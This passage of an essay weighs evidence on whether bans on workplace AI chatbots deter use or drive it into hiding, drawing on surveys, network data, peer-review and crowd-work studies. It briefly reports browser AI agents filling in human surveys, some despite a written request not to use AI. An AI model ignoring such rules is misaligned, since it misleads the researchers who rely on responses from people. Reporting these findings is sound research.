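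Forty-nine of the 53 publications relied entirely on self-reports. Researchers can't use a correlation between fear of detection and stated intentions to calculate what share of people were deterred. They have to observe behaviour, and a few have done so for *cyberloafing*, the private use of the internet during working hours.

Shepherd and Mejias (2016), in *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders*, used a company's internet logs to measure how employees responded to two reminders. After a mild reminder that company systems were for business use only, non-work browsing fell by 12%, then returned to its old level after a week. About a year later, a sterner message told employees that the company was monitoring them and would penalise violations. Non-work browsing fell by 33% and was still below its old level three weeks later. If restrictions deterred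 the same shares of AI use, the break-even ratios would be about 1.1 and 1.5. The measured falls in browsing may overstate deterrence, because the logs don't record browsing that employees moved to their phones.

The results are less encouraging over a longer period. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) found that monitoring reduced cyberloafing at first, but this effect was gone four months later. Monitoring also made employees less willing to do more than their jobs required, and that effect persisted. Hensel and Kacprzak, whose study is in the same appendix, found that punishing violators influenced them and their unpunished colleagues for at least three months, though the study had no control group. Perhaps employees stop worrying about monitoring once they notice that nobody is punished.

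Private browsing at work is an imperfect comparison for AI use. People browse for their own enjoyment and know their employer gets nothing from it, but someone who uses a chatbot to finish a report can believe they are helping the company. I expect this makes AI use harder to deter.

Detecting AI use is also difficult. Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. In their tests, it detected all 12 artificial agents in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. Since the program scans every hour, it would probably catch someone who used such an agent all day. It can't detect AI use on personal phones. Stricter enforcement on company laptops therefore raises the chance of being caught there, but it also gives people a reason to switch to their phones, where that chance is close to zero.

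Their program shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything. Some evidence supports this approach. Glassman and colleagues used archival data to study an internet filter and found that asking employees to confirm that they wanted to continue reduced cyberloafing more than blocking sites or setting quotas did.

### Are these rules for show?

Critics suspect that many bans exist so that management can tell clients and regulators it has done something, and they are probably right about some of them. In early 2023, when companies were announcing restrictions one after another, a company could easily have copied a competitor's ban without planning to enforce it.

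Companies gave specific reasons for their restrictions. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon had warned employees against uploading confidential information to chatbots and that JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT, at a time when OpenAI was warning users not to upload anything sensitive. Samsung imposed its ban after three known leaks and followed it with an in-house alternative. The Australian infrastructure organisations that more recently blocked DeepSeek were following government advice. Their block leaves staff with plenty of other chatbots, so obeying it inconveniences them little.

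An employer's actions after announcing a rule are a better test of its motives than the announcement. It can check whether people follow the rule, respond when they don't, and give them another way to do the work. An employer that does none of this should probably expect a small drop in use that soon disappears, as happened with the mild reminder in Shepherd and Mejias's study. Once the deterred share is back to zero, the break-even ratio is 1, so the ban backfires if hiding makes use even slightly more harmful.

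## The case for providing an approved tool before restricting others

A third view is that organisations should supply a good approved tool before restricting others. Its supporters think people turn to unsanctioned AI mainly because a chatbot would speed up their work and they have no approved one to use. Samsung's device division did the reverse, banning chatbots first and allowing them three years later.

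The order matters because it changes how much employees lose by obeying a restriction. An employee without an approved tool loses all the time a chatbot would save, while one with a comparable tool only has to switch accounts. In the formula for lost benefits, b is close to zero for the second employee because the alternative also uses a chatbot. Obeying also uses up less of that employee's compliance budget. An employee who still opens a personal account can no longer justify it by saying that the job was impossible otherwise.

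If this view is right, people should stop using personal AI accounts for work when their employer supplies a tool. The BBC's report gives some reason to doubt this, because the two employees in it, Peter and John, both had an approved tool and preferred another.

### Employer support and AI use in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers in late 2024 to answer questions about chatbots and their employer's policy on them. Humlum and Vestergaard received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, teachers and office clerks. Because people who like chatbots might be keener to respond, the researchers randomly varied the prize respondents could win, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes drew in more people, and their answers were much like everyone else's.

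About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed chatbots without encouraging them, and 6% said it prohibited them. Another 13% said their employer had no policy, and 18% did not know. The survey also asked whether the employer had its own chatbot (an *enterprise chatbot*) and whether it had arranged training. The table gives the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot at work, adjusted for differences in occupation, age, gender and experience.

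| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Enterprise chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily chatbot use was 7% where the employer did none of these things, 18% with encouragement alone, and 28% with all three. An enterprise chatbot on its own made almost no difference to daily use. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, the share who had ever used one was less than three percentage points higher if the employer also had its own chatbot.

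These results fit poorly with a simple version of the replacement view, in which staff switch to an approved tool once their company buys licences. Many people apparently also need to hear that their employer wants them to use AI. Users who had an enterprise chatbot but no encouragement were slightly less likely to report saving more than an hour a day than users whose employer did nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers introduce these chatbots to prevent misuse rather than to raise productivity. Easy access may also attract people who have less use for a chatbot, which would lower the average time saved without making anyone worse off.

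### Total use and unsanctioned use

Humlum and Vestergaard call these comparisons descriptive. Employers chose whether to support AI, and some may have done so because their staff were already using it. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for a firm's age, size and productivity and for each worker's tasks. It also held when they relied on what a worker's colleagues said about the employer, so the pattern is not only due to keen users noticing encouragement more. These checks don't rule out that enthusiastic workplaces buy more licences.

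The 41% also covers everyone whose employer did none of the three things in the table, including employers that allowed chatbots as well as the few that prohibited them, so it doesn't measure use under a ban. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), compared workers whose employer prohibited chatbots with all other workers and found a statistically significant difference in use at every frequency, from daily use to ever having tried one. Presumably the workers under a ban used chatbots less. But the other group includes everyone whose employer encouraged chatbots, so there would be a gap even if bans had no effect. A comparison with workers whose employer had no policy would be more informative.

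The biggest limitation for the replacement view is that the survey measures only total use. Suppose that 41 of 100 workers in a workplace with no support use chatbots, all on personal accounts. The employer then provides encouragement, training and an enterprise chatbot, and 93 workers use AI. If 42 of them use personal accounts at least some of the time, personal-account use has increased, even though most of the 93 don't need personal accounts.

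The Danish figures for individual products don't settle this either. Around 60% of workers whose employer had an enterprise chatbot had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 52% of those whose employer had none. Some in the first group may have been using personal accounts alongside the company's chatbot. However, many enterprise chatbots are versions of ChatGPT with added data protection, and the survey did not ask which account people used.

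### Personal accounts and company accounts

Network data can distinguish personal AI accounts from those managed by an organisation. Netskope, which sells software for controlling what staff send to AI services, publishes such data in its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026. The data are anonymised records from millions of users between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026). Over the year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%.

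Netskope was less optimistic halfway through that period. In research covered by Electronics Media's *Netskope Threat Labs*, it estimated that shadow AI made up over half of AI application adoption in May 2025, although companies were already moving towards approved tools.

The share of AI users on personal accounts fell, as the replacement view predicts, but the number of people using those accounts rose by roughly 80%, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year. An organisation that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have 300 a year later, with 141 (47%) on personal accounts. This estimate is rough because Netskope's shares and its growth figure may not be averages of the same kind.

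Without company accounts, the number might have risen even more. In this example, 159 people now use only a company account. The company's tool has probably kept some, but not all, of them off personal accounts, because some would have opened one anyway and others would have waited for permission to use AI. Netskope's figures probably leave out AI use on people's own phones.

An employer could test whether providing an approved tool reduces unsanctioned use by giving licences to a random half of its staff and comparing how often each half uses personal accounts. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* cites an experiment by Dillon and colleagues that randomly offered workers Microsoft Copilot. The firm they worked for strongly influenced whether they accepted, which fits the Danish finding that encouragement matters. But we can't tell from Copilot take-up how many workers stopped using something else.

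### From a ban to Copilot in the US House

The US House of Representatives banned Copilot and then supplied it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the House limited staff to the paid version of ChatGPT in June 2023, then banned Copilot in March 2024. Telecomlive's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI arrives in the US House of Representatives* attributes the Copilot ban to concerns about data leaks and describes it as a ban on AI use. That seems too strong, because staff apparently still had a permitted tool in paid ChatGPT.

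Technical staff began testing Copilot in June 2025. That September, Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that up to 6,000 licences would be available for a year, and FedScoop reported that they would go to a "sizable portion of staff" in each office. Administrators were also considering other vendors' products. At a hearing published as the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), a subcommittee chair said that 150 Member offices had licences by 17 December and that the rest were due to be offered them in January. Committees had to write a plan for using AI before receiving theirs. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) reports that the House released a secure AI chatbot to all staff in June 2026 after a pilot.

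Many staff remained confused about the rules even as Copilot spread. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee in March that staff in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill felt behind and were "unsure of what is permitted". Wilson had a reason to emphasise the problem, because she works for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, and was asking the subcommittee to fund a new office for training and support. People who attend training may also be less confident than those who don't. But her account is consistent with the Danish survey, in which providing a chatbot without encouraging people to use it had little relation to how many used AI every day.

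The House has since developed training for different roles, and its AI staff meet with offices to explain which tools they may use. This is close to what supporters of the replacement view recommend. Judging whether it worked would require knowing how many staff used personal accounts during the Copilot ban and how many still do, which the number of licences doesn't measure.

### Why people with an approved tool use others

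Netskope found that the share of AI users who switch between personal and company accounts grew from 4% to 9% over the year. It concludes that organisations still have work to do to match the convenience and features that people want. But the number of people with company accounts grew just as fast, so the share of them who also used a personal account barely changed. It was 16% at the start of the year (4 of every 25) and about 15% at the end (9 of every 62). Roughly six in seven people with a company account did not also use a personal one, at least in the use Netskope could see. This gives more support than Netskope's reading does to the view that company accounts replace personal ones.

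In Denmark, people combined tools more often. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 39% of workers who used Microsoft Copilot daily also used ChatGPT daily, compared with 11% of all workers. Some may have had approval for both, but a company that provides only Copilot could still end up with many employees who also use ChatGPT.

One reason is that the other tool may be better for the task, as John thought Cursor was. An approved tool can also fall behind. Wilson told the subcommittee that it was not uncommon for the House to take more than a year to authorise new technology, and that some submissions never received a formal response, while AI products gain significant new capabilities every few months. A tool that was competitive when the review began may be mediocre by the time staff receive it. An employer that wants to replace personal accounts therefore has to keep improving its tool, or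 at least let staff choose from more than one.

Some employees may also prefer a personal account because they don't want their employer to have a record of their AI use. A credible promise not to use those records to judge performance might persuade them to switch to the approved tool, but better features would not.

The managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed in Australia said that shadow AI continued after their organisations had approved tools. Unmet need can explain some of this, if the tools were poor or available only to some staff. But if all remaining use counts as proof of unmet need, no evidence could count against the replacement view. That view is more useful as a claim about how many people switch when they get a reasonably good tool, and Netskope's data suggest that many do.

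### How much safer the approved tool has to be

Providing an approved tool usually increases AI use, which a ban is meant to reduce. More use means more chances to expose data or rely on a false answer, so total harm can rise even if each use becomes safer.

Suppose that before the employer supplies a tool, all use is on personal accounts and each use does an average harm of h_u. Afterwards, total use grows by a factor g. A share s of the new total stays on personal accounts and does the same harm as before, while each use of the approved tool does an average harm of h_a. Total harm then falls only if

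g × (s × h_u + (1 − s) × h_a) < h_u

or, put differently, only if h_a / h_u is less than (1/g − s) / (1 − s).

To illustrate with the Danish figures, we can count each user as one unit of use and assume that the employer's support caused the whole difference. The increase from 41 to 93 users then makes g about 2.3.

| Share still on personal accounts (s) | Approved use must be less harmful than this share of personal use |
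|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 7% |
| 0.45 | Total harm rises even if approved use is harmless |

If everyone moves to the approved tool, it has to be a bit less than half as harmful per use. If two fifths of use stays on personal accounts, the approved tool has to be almost harmless. The requirement is stricter for daily users, whose share rises from 7% to 28%, because g is 4. Supporters of the view therefore want to restrict other tools once the approved one is in place, because the restriction then lowers s and much of the use it displaces goes to the approved tool.

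Netskope's software detects when people send sensitive data to AI services against their organisation's policy, which gives a rough measure of total harm. Over the year, the average organisation's detected violations doubled to 223 a month. Prompts, or requests to a chatbot, grew sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Of the violations, 42% involved source code and 32% involved regulated data, such as personal or medical records.

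Company accounts don't explain the whole increase, because AI use would have grown without them. A violation on a company account may also do less harm if a contract prevents the provider from training on the data. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI, so Netskope probably missed many violations. Netskope, which sells software to detect them, thinks the true problem is worse.

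An approved tool can also create risks that a consumer chatbot doesn't have. According to The Decoder's *US House starts pilot program with Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant*, the House's version of Copilot can connect to emails and stored documents. A staffer who pastes a paragraph into ChatGPT exposes that paragraph, but an assistant with access to a mailbox could expose everything in it. Netskope warns about tools with excessive permissions and about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI will read. Better contracts with the provider do little to reduce either risk.

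Supplying an approved chatbot does not address the AI features built into other software. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports Netskope's finding that 64% of users in Europe use AI applications directly, while 95% use applications with built-in AI features. Even if all staff switch to the approved chatbot, they may still send data to AI through a note-taking or design program.

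An approved tool can increase total harm and still be worth providing, because the additional uses also have benefits. If a company doubles its use of AI and total harm rises by a tenth, it may well consider the result worthwhile. But it is then accepting more harm in return for more productive staff, so it should not present the tool to its clients as a safety measure.

### The wait for an approved tool

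The advice to provide an approved tool before restricting others is least helpful in the months before an organisation has one to offer. The House gave all its staff a chatbot 27 months after it banned Copilot. An employer that allows consumer chatbots during such a wait may have leaks like those in Samsung's chip division, but if it bans them, staff may get into the habit of using personal accounts.

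Shortening the wait would help under either policy. Wilson proposes that the House stop putting every product through the same security review. It would quickly clear minor updates to authorised products, and tools that comparable government bodies already use safely, but would still fully review tools that need sensitive data about Members or constituents. She also wants congressional support agencies to compare at least two products before committing to one, and to have the staff who do the work lead the trials, because their support determines whether anyone uses the tool.

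Wilson thinks some institutions also set their standards too high. She cites the Library of Congress, whose acting head had told the same subcommittee that its research service could not accept a single false statement or bad citation from AI. No current system meets that standard, so an organisation that waits for one that does will have no approved tool, and staff who want help with a summary will have only unapproved ones. The research service has a point, since members of Congress rely on its accuracy, but it could still approve AI for tasks where a person checks the result anyway.

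Once a tool is available, restricting the rest seems fairly easy. Netskope found that 90% of organisations block at least some AI applications, and that the average organisation blocks ten that someone has tried to use. The most frequently blocked was ZeroGPT, a service for detecting AI-written text, which 45% of organisations block because people have to upload the text they want to check. Over the year, the number of AI applications that Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number the average organisation uses rose only from six to eight.

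Netskope attributes this to the blocks. They may explain part of it, but most employees would never have tried more than a few of the 1,600 applications anyway. Blocking an obscure AI detector is also a much easier test than blocking ChatGPT at a company where half the staff use it every day.

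## How much use a restriction stops

Several studies check finished work for signs of AI, which helps to estimate what share of use a restriction deters. Unlike a network log, this method works regardless of the device or account someone used.

### A randomised experiment with crowd workers

Crowd workers do short online tasks for pay, often for researchers who need text written by people. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 720 workers on the platform Prolific to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

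The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of nine groups, which combined three instructions with three page designs. Workers read either nothing about AI, a request to use their own words, or an explicit instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring this. The page showed the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or with copying and pasting disabled. To estimate AI use in each group, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries by OpenAI's models.

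| Estimated AI use | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

With no restriction, an estimated 27.6% of workers used AI. With the explicit instruction and the image, 15.9% did. The deterred share is therefore

d = (27.6 − 15.9) / 27.6 ≈ 0.42

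and the remaining use would have to become more than about 1.7 times as harmful (the break-even ratio) for the restriction to backfire.

The explicit instruction had a much smaller effect without the image, lowering AI use to 24.0%, for a deterred share of 0.13 and a break-even ratio of 1.15. Each group had only about 80 workers, so this drop could be due to chance. Averaging across the three page designs gives a steadier estimate because it uses three times as many workers. By that estimate, the instruction reduced AI use from 24.4% to 18.6%, or by about a quarter. Averaged across the instructions, the image and the disabled copying each reduced it by slightly more than a quarter. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect.

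These figures may understate deterrence. If the classifier wrongly attributes some human summaries to AI, it does so in every group, and those errors remain even when people obey the restriction. For example, if five percentage points of each estimate are errors, real use fell from 22.6% to 10.9% with the instruction and the image, which raises the deterred share to 0.52 and the break-even ratio to 2.1.

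An employer's ban could deter a larger or smaller share of people than the ban in this experiment did. It might deter more because the workers in the experiment were doing a single task for strangers and had no job to lose. It might deter fewer because employees who obey lose time every day, while these workers lost only a few minutes. The experiment also took place when ChatGPT was eight months old. Workers who said they often used AI in daily life were considerably more likely to use it for the task, and such people are now far more common. Chatbots also read images easily today, so showing the text as an image would probably stop fewer people.

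### What people admit to

After the task, Veselovsky and colleagues asked the workers whether they had used AI and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. Among workers who had ordinary text, 15.8% of those given no instruction about AI said yes, compared with 3.0% of those given the explicit instruction.

Based on these answers alone, the instruction would appear to have stopped four fifths of AI use, and the break-even ratio would be above 5. The classifier's estimates for the same two groups give a deterred share of 0.13 and a ratio of 1.15. The simplest explanation is that the instruction persuaded a few people not to use AI and many more not to admit it. A stricter test flagged only the clearest cases, such as people who finished faster than anyone could plausibly read the abstract and type a summary. Of the 31 workers it flagged across the experiment, only 11 admitted using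 AI.

Most of the damage comes from AI use that workers don't admit, because a researcher who needs human summaries can throw out those from workers who admit using AI. With no instruction, the classifier estimated 27.6% use and 15.8% of workers admitted it, which leaves about 12% of summaries with hidden AI use. With the explicit instruction, the same subtraction leaves 21%. If both estimates are right, telling people not to use AI backfired by nearly doubling hidden use, even though total use fell slightly. Combining the instruction with the image avoided this, because total use fell far enough to leave about 9% hidden.

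The calculation is rough because it assumes that the classifier counted everyone who admitted using AI, and because only around a dozen workers in one group and two or three in the other admitted it. It is still some of the most direct evidence that bans make people hide their use, but it also suggests that a restriction can reduce hidden use if it deters enough people.

The explicit instruction may also have made the summaries worse. The researchers counted how many of the abstract's key terms, such as a medical trial's participants and outcome, each summary kept. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of them, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. Among the summaries attributed to people, those written under the explicit instruction kept 6.2% less of this information than the rest. This may be because the other groups included more AI-assisted summaries that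 the classifier missed. A less complete human summary is still the right data for studying how people summarise, but an employer who just wants a good summary would count the difference as part of the benefit lost to the restriction.

### More recent tests

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 as a partial replication. They looked for AI use mainly through records of copying and pasting. They flagged 4 of the 50 Prolific participants who received no request about AI, and none of a separate group of 50 who were asked to agree to complete the survey without it.

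Four people used AI without the request and none did with it, but that difference is too small to rule out chance, and Xu and Malkin call the result inconclusive. The low rate of AI use without any restriction is more informative. It was only 8%, compared with 27.6% on the same platform two years earlier, even though chatbots had since become much better and more popular. The researchers measured AI use differently, but the task probably matters too. Using a chatbot saves much more effort on summarising a medical abstract than on saying how you feel about drones. A ban can deter only the people who want to use AI for the task.

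Xu and Malkin also used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowd-work platform with a reputation for careless answers. They flagged 84% of people who faced no restriction for AI use. When they disabled copying and pasting for another group, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. The restriction may therefore have stopped up to two thirds of AI use, but 29% of the restricted group gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Many people who could no longer paste in an answer apparently didn't bother to write a proper one, so the restriction hardly improved the responses for survey researchers.

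Again, asking people about their use revealed little. Xu and Malkin flagged five people across their three Prolific groups, and all five denied using AI.

In February 2026, they also tested how AI agents respond to the restriction. They told each of three agents that work inside a web browser to fill in the survey 30 times with a request not to use AI and 30 times without it. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 surveys without the request and none with it. Perplexity's agent completed 21 without it and 7 with it, while Google's Gemini refused every time. A written rule may therefore stop some use that the person would have gone ahead with, if the agent sees the rule and its developer has trained it to respect such rules. People can still ask an ordinary chatbot for answers, and newer versions of these agents may behave differently.

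### Peer reviewers who agreed to a ban

Academic peer reviewers resemble employees more than crowd workers do, because they are professionals with reputations to protect, handle confidential documents, and are usually short of time.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers in 2026. Policy A prohibited any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and authors could require that their paper's reviewers follow Policy A. Reviewers who had required this for their own paper had to be willing to follow Policy A themselves.

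The organisers then checked whether reviewers had kept to Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 795 reviews in which 506 people had used AI after agreeing not to. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the conference rejected their 497 papers. The organisers had warned of this penalty, which is severe for an academic.

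The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some uses of AI. The detected rate of violations under Policy A was therefore higher. Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many reviews fell under Policy A. If half did, the detected rate was about 2%, and if a quarter did, it was about 4%.

The true rate is probably higher still, because the organisers could detect AI only when it left particular traces in the text of a review. They say they may have caught only some of the most careless cases. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided also broke Policy A, but would have left no such trace. The figure of 795 is a reliable minimum, since the organisers checked every flagged review by hand and put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

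Even the true violation rate would not be enough to work out what share of AI use the ban prevented, because reviewers helped choose their own policy. Everyone who ended up under Policy A had either asked for it or said they would accept either policy. Many presumably disliked using AI for reviews and would have used little of it without a rule. Suppose 10% of them would have used AI if allowed and 5% did so under the ban, so the ban stopped half of their AI use. If only 6% would have used it, the ban stopped a sixth. An employer that bans AI for all its staff can't expect a similar violation rate, because its ban would include the people who most want to use AI.

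ICML's rules allowed the organisers to assign some reviewers to a policy at random and compare the results. This could provide the missing comparison for reviewers willing to accept either policy, but not for those who strongly preferred Policy B.

Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged 21% of reviews at another machine learning conference, ICLR, to be AI-generated. The difference between that figure and ICML's 1% can't be credited to ICML's ban, because Pangram's software looks for AI-written text in general, while ICML used a narrower method and acted only on reviewers who had agreed to the ban.

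### Before and after a ban at ten journals

A better comparison comes from the American Association for Cancer Research, whose ten journals prohibited generative AI in peer review in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI detector on 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. The detector wrongly flagged only four of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release.

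In the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34. That is a drop of 26%, though Evanko and Di Natale describe it as more than 50%. The number then began to rise linearly again. The detector flagged 348 comments in 2024, an average of 87 a quarter, which is nearly twice as many as before the ban.

The ban may still have been working. AI use was growing quickly everywhere, and without the ban there might have been 120 flagged comments a quarter instead of 87. The ban may also have made some reviewers stop for good while others, who had never used AI for reviews, started. Measuring how much of the effect lasted would require a comparison with similar journals that had no ban. Authors, whom the reviewing ban didn't cover, are not a good comparison group because they have different reasons to use AI, such as polishing their English. In 2024, the detector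 flagged 23% of the abstracts they submitted and 4.8% of reviewer comments.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, by He and Bu (2025), compares journals with and without an AI policy, covering 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. AI-assisted writing grew equally fast in both groups. This is weak evidence that bans don't work, because only 27 of the journals prohibited authors from using AI. Another 3,556 allowed it as long as authors disclosed it. There is little reason to expect a disclosure rule to reduce AI use, except among authors who would be embarrassed to disclose it.

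Few authors obeyed the disclosure rules either. He and Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or one in a thousand, disclosed using AI. Not all of the 75,000 papers used AI or appeared in journals that required disclosure, but He and Bu estimated that by early 2025 AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure. So people who hide their AI use have not always broken a ban. Some authors may not know about the disclosure rule, and others may worry that reviewers will think less of their work.

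### Students

Outright bans are uncommon in education, as they are at work. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reviews 55 policy documents, of which 4 prohibit generative AI by default, 24 permit it with limits, and 14 leave the decision to individual staff or programmes. Of the 23 documents that take a position on AI-text detection software, 16 avoid or ban it and only one requires it. A student who breaks a ban on AI in coursework may therefore face little risk of being caught.

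Students expect to use AI less under a ban. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) asked students at Middlebury College in Vermont how likely they would be to use AI in a class under each of four policies, and analysed 634 responses. With no restrictions, 52.5% said they would be likely to use it. This fell to 42.2% if the class had no explicit policy, 40.9% if students had to cite their use, and 13.3% under a ban.

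Each student rated all four policies in the same question, which may have encouraged different answers for each. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, avoided this in Norway by randomly assigning each student to a single policy. According to Contractor and Reyes, the ban reduced intended use by 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women. A ban may therefore change who uses AI as well as how many people do, and leave any advantage from AI mostly to male students. Some Middlebury students thought bans were unfair because students who obey them have to compete with those who don't.

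These are predictions about a hypothetical rule, and they imply far more deterrence than researchers have found by examining people's work.

| Restriction | Basis of the estimate | Deterred share | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers told not to use AI, all page designs | Classifier | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Reviewers banned from using AI at ten journals, first quarter | AI detector | 0.26 | 1.4 |
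| Crowd workers told not to use AI and shown an image | Classifier | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Hypothetical ban at Middlebury compared with unrestricted use | Students' predictions | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| Crowd workers told not to use AI, ordinary text | Workers' admissions | 0.81 | 5.3 |

Some of the gap may be real, since students risk a disciplinary case and crowd workers don't. But the crowd workers' admissions and the classifier's estimates differ just as widely, even though both come from the same experiment. A break-even ratio based on self-reports is probably much too high.

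Survey data suggest that many students use AI even when their institution discourages or prohibits it. Gallup surveyed about 3,800 American college students for the Lumina Foundation in October 2025, using an online panel that people sign up for. *Most College Students Use AI Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) reports that 53% of them said their institution discouraged or prohibited AI in coursework, and 13% of all students said they never used it for schoolwork. Even if that entire 13% attended the institutions that discouraged or prohibited AI, about three quarters of the students there (40 of every 53) would still have used it for schoolwork.

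That figure is a minimum for how many students used AI at all, and it is weak evidence of how many broke a rule. "Discourages" can describe many policies, and a student at a college that discourages AI may use it only in courses that allow it. The students may also use AI less often than they otherwise would, which would count as deterrence.

Comparing two sections of the same course should give a clearer answer. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) describes two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts, taught by the same instructor on the same days. The 29 students in one section could use AI if they disclosed it, and received guidance on how to do so. The 28 students in the other could not use it as a substitute for their own work.

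Exam results showed no detectable difference between the sections. By the end of the semester, students in both used AI about equally often in their other courses, so the ban doesn't seem to have put students off AI in general. But the researchers didn't measure how much students under the ban used AI in that course. Homework scores were high in both sections, which is consistent with students in both getting help outside class, but also with easy homework. The instructor chose which section would have the ban instead of assigning it at random, and there were so few students that only a large difference would have been detectable.

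### Workers who obey

All these studies look for people who break a rule. People who obey an employer's ban are harder to find because they leave no trace in a network log or a finished report. A Danish survey reached some of them by asking workers why they did not use ChatGPT.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024, a year before the survey behind *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The published version, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), covers 18,000 respondents. For each of six typical tasks, workers said whether ChatGPT could halve the time they needed and whether they planned to use it in the next two weeks. In more than half of the cases where they said ChatGPT could halve the time, they didn't plan to use it.

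When asked why, 35% said their employer restricted its use, and 43% said they needed training. Fewer than 10% were afraid of becoming dependent on the technology or losing their job to it. Restrictions were a more common obstacle in occupations that handle sensitive information, such as financial advice and law. Financial advisers were also the least likely to have used ChatGPT (34%, compared with 79% of software developers).

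This is good evidence against the strongest version of the backfire view, that almost everyone ignores a ban. These workers thought ChatGPT would save them a lot of time, but many cited their employer's rules as a reason for not using it. They had little reason to make this up, although blaming a rule may be easier than admitting a lack of interest.

Humlum and Vestergaard also tried to increase demand by showing a random group of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their tasks. These workers' opinions moved closer to the experts' and mostly stayed there, but two weeks later they were no more likely to have used ChatGPT than workers who hadn't seen the assessments. Restrictions and the need for training seem to have held them back too. Convincing people that a tool is useful may not be enough to make them use it against their employer's wishes, at least within two weeks.

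The 35%, however, describes only people who weren't planning to use ChatGPT. It leaves out everyone who faced a restriction and used it anyway, so it isn't the share of potential users whom restrictions deterred. Suppose a firm restricts ChatGPT and 35 employees avoid it for that reason. The restriction has deterred at most 35 of 40 potential users, or 88%, if 5 others use it anyway, but at most 35% if 65 others do. The true share could be lower in either case, because workers could give more than one reason for not using ChatGPT. Someone who also needed training, for example, might not have used it even if the employer had allowed it.

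## What workplace surveys and network data show

Workplace surveys mostly count people who use AI despite restrictions. Published rates of unsanctioned use range from about a quarter of workers to the 71% Microsoft reported for Britain, and one 2025 headline gave 90%. Much of the spread arises because researchers asked different people different questions.

The largest survey, the academic study *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of them working. Canale and Soulis took their figures on policy breaches and concealed use from this global study. Three more surveys come from technology companies: 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* and PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). The fifth,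 MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), comes from an MIT project that promotes its own framework for connecting AI agents.

| Survey | Who ran and paid for it | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | University of Melbourne, with funding from the university and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries who use AI at work | Using AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
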